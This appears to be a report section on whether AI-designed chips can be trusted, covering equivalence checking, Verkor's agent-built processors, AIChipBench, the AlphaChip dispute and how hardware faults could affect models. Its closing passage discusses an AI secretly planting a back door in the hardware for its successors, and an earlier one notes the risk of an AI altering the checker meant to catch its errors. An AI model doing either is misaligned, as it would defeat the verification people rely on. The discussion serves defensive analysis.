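DO-254, the corresponding standard for electronic hardware in aircraft, takes a similar approach. Developers first identify the tool and what they use it for. If they independently assess its output, they don't have to assess the tool any further. Otherwise, the requirements depend on how serious a hardware failure would be. They are stricter for design tools, which can introduce errors, than for verification tools, which can only fail to detect them.

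Under both standards, then, a team can use an AI rewriter it doesn't trust if it has good reason to trust the check. The equivalence checker could miss an error, so it needs its own assessment. A second, independent checker or a certificate that another program can verify would support that assessment. The team would also have to show that the AI agent can't change the checker's settings, because the check would otherwise depend on the tool whose errors it is supposed to catch.

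## Whether automated design can be trusted with a whole chip

Equivalence checking works best when an AI system changes one circuit in a design that engineers already trust. AI agents now also produce whole designs from a written description. *ChipOmni* (2026) reports that an agent took a small system-on-chip of about 224,000 logic cells from a plain-language specification to a finished layout, without human intervention after the start.

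People in the field disagree about how far to trust chip designs written by AI. Some say it doesn't matter who or what designed a circuit if a proof shows that the circuit is correct. Others reply that engineers have no trusted circuit to compare a new design with, or that AI will produce designs faster than anyone can review them.

### Proof regardless of authorship

Chip companies already manufacture circuits that no person wrote or read. For decades, engineers have used synthesis tools to turn code into gates, and equivalence checks to confirm that the gates match the code. A complete proof that a rewrite always gives the right outputs is equally valid whether the rewrite came from an engineer, a synthesis tool or a language model. A deliberate change to the outputs would also make the proof fail, even if a reviewer missed it.

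Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, applied this idea to a whole project. A specialist in formal methods, he spent five weeks directing a group of Claude agents that produced mathematical proofs, a compiler and a processor based on the open instruction set RISC-V. He decided what he wanted and read the statements the agents had proved. He wrote none of the RTL and reviewed none of the proofs, relying on the kernel of the proof language Lean to check them.

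Reading only the statements of the main theorems can save a lot of reading, since the mathematical part of the project has more than 320,000 lines of Lean but only 73 main theorems. For each result, the agents also write a simpler statement and prove that it follows from the original. A reader of the simpler version may miss some of what the agents proved, but won't be misled into thinking they proved more.

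The hardware proofs cover much less. In the version of the processor that Hickey measured, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit registers) came from designs that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from Verilog that the agents wrote directly. Equivalence checks can show that synthesis preserved that Verilog's behavior, but not that the behavior was right. Hickey submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, which expects to deliver the chip in May 2027, so nobody has tested it in silicon.

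The comparison with synthesis is strong for rewrites, but it has limits. Many companies have used the same synthesis tools on many manufactured chips, while an AI agent's next circuit may be unlike any it has produced before. The agent's track record is therefore less reassuring, and checking each circuit matters more. A synthesis tool also starts from RTL, while an agent may start from an English description that leaves much of the circuit's behavior open.

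### Designs without a reference

Tan and colleagues found that a language model can interpret one description in several ways. At most six of the ten circuits written from the same description passed the official tests. After the researchers added explicit rules to the description and allowed one round of repairs based on counterexamples, all ten circuits passed on each of the five tasks. The method helped less on parts of a floating-point unit, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate for a single attempt rose from 5.6% to 22.2%.

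A more complete specification is a program that computes exactly what the chip should do. *AIChipBench* supplies one for each of its accelerators, which run small language models. The program gives the correct outputs at every step and the correct values in the chip's memory. Agents can compare their designs with it on public tests, and a separate evaluator then runs hidden tests.

Even with an exact reference, testing missed many errors. The agents produced 148 designs that passed every public test and then failed the final evaluation. The researchers also used new inputs and conditions to retest 69 designs that had passed the final evaluation. Of these, 45 failed, although the new tests were no longer than the earlier ones. Some errors affected only stored values, so checking only the outputs would have missed them.

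The four AI agents that produced these results had fixed limits on time and computing, and a company could test its designs for much longer. But the results support the view that a new accelerator needs more than a good set of tests. Formal proof could cover only part of what the tests miss, since the benchmark's own formal checks cover reduced versions of the control logic rather than the whole accelerator.

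### Verkor's 12-hour processor

The best-known example of a processor designed by an AI agent comes from Verkor, a chip-design startup. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the company's agent turned a 219-word specification into a RISC-V processor layout in 12 hours. The specification asked for a simple five-stage pipeline, a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The finished design reached 1.48 GHz.

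The specification was more complete than its length suggests. It referred to the RISC-V instruction set, and Verkor gave the agent the long public manual that defines it. Verkor also supplied Spike, a program that simulates a RISC-V processor and so provides the correct result of every instruction. Designers of a new accelerator often have no such reference.

The agent tested each module separately and then ran whole programs on the simulated processor, comparing its register writes and memory accesses with Spike's. In one test, the third register write was wrong, and the agent traced the problem to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and executed it instead of discarding it. The comparison with Spike made this kind of error easy to find.

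Krishna and colleagues describe no formal proof, so an error that only a rare combination of instructions triggers could remain. They call the processor "Linux-capable", but the test programs they name are MD5, which computes checksums, and CoreMark, a speed benchmark. Linux normally needs interrupts, which the specification doesn't mention.

The wording of the specification also mattered. When it didn't limit cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The researchers think experienced engineers still need to guide the system.

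Nobody had manufactured Verkor's processor when Tom's Hardware covered it in spring 2026 in *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, and there seems to be no public report of a finished chip since. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometer process that no factory offers, so Verkor would first have to redo the physical design for a real process. According to the article, a commercial chip would still need five to ten human experts.

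Kai-Chieh Hsu, an independent researcher, did similar work with a consumer AI subscription. He took a five-stage RISC-V processor to a layout in the same academic process, at 1.50 GHz on the first attempt. Some critics have suggested that language models can design these processors easily because their training data includes public RISC-V designs. Verkor rejects this argument, but its next project was a better test.

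In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the agent spent 80 hours building an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method Google had recently published for compressing a language model's working memory. The design reached its target speed for an FPGA. Verkor knew of no existing hardware for the method that the agent could have copied.

This design was harder to check than the processor. It rounds numbers differently from the Python program that served as its reference, so small mismatches were normal, and the agent had to trace each one to find out whether it was a bug. The agent found one error, in a circuit that computes exponentials. Because Verkor had few simulation servers, the test of the complete language model used only 64 tokens of context, while real uses can involve tens of thousands.

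The agent also built a 32-bit floating-point adder and tested it on 918,000 inputs, some chosen to cover special cases. If a fault affected one input pair in a million, that many random tests would have a 40% chance of missing it. Verkor reports only tests, but a proof could cover every input. It could check the adder against the IEEE standard's definition of correct sums, adapted to the adder's simplified treatment of very small numbers.

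### More designs than people can review

*Architecture 2.0* (2026), a textbook in preparation by Vijay Janapa Reddi, supports using AI in chip design but raises concerns about its speed. In the chapter *Architectural Claims and Design Loops*, Reddi warns that automation can turn slow human drift into "high-velocity, catastrophic failure" when the checks break down. In *What the Architect Owns*, he proposes making a person accountable for every part of the process.

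Verkor's experience partly supports this concern. Krishna and colleagues call human review the major bottleneck, and the only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the main requirements in advance. Yet they expect agents to let a team of 100 people explore many designs at once and finish the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36.

Some companies would rather remove people from the process. In *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, Li (2026), writing for the startup Nova Silicon, argues that the only technique that would really change the industry is "an AI system that works autonomously". He proposes measuring a design system's speed against that of the AI model rather than a human engineer, a standard by which any human approval counts as a delay.

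*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, taken in a student competition. Students used a language model to write and revise the code, and relied on conventional tools to determine whether each revision was acceptable. Eleven designs passed the physical checks for manufacture, nine of them finished by mentors and professional engineers. The organizers say that the result doesn't show a language model designing a correct chip autonomously.

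The concern about review is strongest for new designs that are tested rather than proven correct, because reviewers have to judge the design itself instead of only the assumptions behind a proof.

Companies also often publish results without the information outsiders need to judge them. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that an AI-designed processor called Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor in tests before manufacture. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, so readers who saw only the first number would have overestimated the benefit of the processor itself.

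### The AlphaChip dispute

The longest public argument over an industrial claim of this kind concerns AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging the large blocks on a chip, such as memories. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. The network places the blocks one at a time and receives a score based on wire length and how crowded the layout is. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human experts.

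Critics questioned whether reinforcement learning beat older layout methods. A 2022 study at Google favored simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, to avoid getting stuck. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with public code and test designs in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since extended.

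Three of AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method properly. They said Cheng's team had skipped pre-training, which lets the network learn from earlier layouts, and had stopped training too early. They also objected that the team had used one-twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, and had tested designs that were not representative of modern chips. The developers added that Google had used AlphaChip in state-of-the-art chips and that other chipmakers had extended it.

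Several of these objections were reasonable, so Cheng and colleagues repeated the work. They used the pre-trained network that Google had released in August 2024, about ten times as many collection processes as before, twice as many training rounds, and designs for 7-nanometer processes. They compared AlphaChip with annealing in nine cases:

| Measure | Result in nine cases |
|---|---|
| Wire length | Annealing was better in seven |
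| AlphaChip's own combined score | Annealing was better in six |
| Total delay beyond the timing targets | AlphaChip was better in six, by the researchers' count |

Annealing also needed much less computing than AlphaChip. On one processor design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and a commercial tool from Cadence fewer than three. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the main measures in five of six cases involving large designs.

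The public evidence doesn't show that AlphaChip is generally better than older methods, although its timing results were often good. It may still work better on Google's own chips, especially if the network has learned from many similar layouts. Outsiders can't test this because, according to Cheng and colleagues, Google had not released all the code and data by November 2025.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in real products, so they were good enough to manufacture, but this doesn't show how much better or worse they were than the alternatives. The same is true of AlphaEvolve's TPU circuits and the AI-optimized parts of OpenAI's Jalapeño. To judge the benefit, readers would need to know what each company compared its circuits with and whether the alternative method was given similar effort and computing time.

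The dispute is about the quality of the layouts. A poor layout may waste power or slow the chip, but the usual physical checks should still keep a faulty one from reaching the factory. An undisclosed error rate for AI-written arithmetic circuits would be more worrying, because a multiplier that gives wrong answers can pass every layout check.

### How a hardware fault could affect a model

A language model produces text one token at a time, so the accelerator stores intermediate results in memory and reuses them for later tokens instead of recomputing them. *AIChipBench* includes a small accelerator with a deliberate fault in this memory. If the next part of the circuit is busy, the memory saves the same result twice. The stored data is wrong from the second step, but the model's scores for possible next tokens first become wrong at the fifth step, and the chosen token at the sixth. A test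 that checks only the first five chosen tokens would miss the fault.

In a real product, such a fault might produce an occasional strange word, more often in long conversations. Programmers could easily mistake this for a flaw in the model. The fault could also undermine safety testing if the testers ran the model on one kind of chip and the company later served it to users on another. A sensible precaution is to repeat important tests on the hardware that will serve users.

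During training, the effect of the chip's errors depends on their pattern. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Suppose the best value for a weight *w* is 3 and its gradient is *w* − 3. Training stops changing the weight when the gradient is zero, so if the chip always adds 0.01 to the gradient, training stops at *w* = 2.99 instead. Random errors that average zero would mostly cancel out over many steps, though a few very large ones could still disrupt training.

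Large training runs divide the work among many machines and add up their gradients. One of Verkor's AI-built designs does this addition inside a network switch and sends the sum to all the machines. If the switch's adder were wrong, every machine would receive the same wrong number. Their copies of the model would stay identical, so comparing the copies would not reveal the problem. Verkor simulated about 23,000 packets with up to 512 numbers each. That is at most about 12 million numbers, far fewer than a large training run adds.

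Companies already deal with individual chips that silently give wrong results. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Engineers can find a damaged chip by repeating its work on another one. But a design fault produces the same wrong answer on every chip of that design, so engineers need to compare the results with a software calculation or a different kind of chip.

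There is no known case of an AI-written circuit damaging a model in this way. Small errors may do little harm, since neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding. The danger is greatest when an error is large, always points in the same direction, or changes what the chip stores for later use.

### AI that improves the chips it runs on

Google and OpenAI have both used AI to improve accelerators that will run later AI models. Some researchers see this as a step toward AI that speeds up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought, lists better chip technology, better software and faster chip production among the feedback loops that could accelerate AI progress.

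Others treat automated design as ordinary engineering. Chip designers have long used computers to design the next generation of computers. Brockman's remark that OpenAI's experts needed only another month to find the same optimizations fits this view. Design-software companies are already selling the technology. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys plans a general release of the platform by the end of 2026.

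The published improvements are too small to drive rapid growth by themselves. If a matrix unit takes up a quarter of a chip, as in the first TPU, shrinking the unit by 10% reduces the chip's area by 2.5%. Repeating that saving for ten generations would reduce the area by about 22%. Manufacturing also slows the loop. OpenAI's schedule for Jalapeño allowed about 13 months between tapeout and deployment, which even instant design would not have shortened. Larger gains would have to come from new architectures or faster manufacturing.

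A more speculative concern is that an AI system could deliberately put a hidden weakness into the hardware that runs its successors. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar attack in software, in which a compiler secretly added a back door to a login program and passed this behavior on to new versions of itself. Nobody has reported an AI system doing anything similar to a chip.

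A back door would be hardest to find in a new design, which has no trusted reference to compare it with. If a secret 128-bit value activated the back door, random tests would have practically no chance of finding it, so engineers would have to look for logic that the specification doesn't explain. They could also run the proof checker on older chips from another manufacturer, so that the verification wouldn't depend on the hardware they were verifying.
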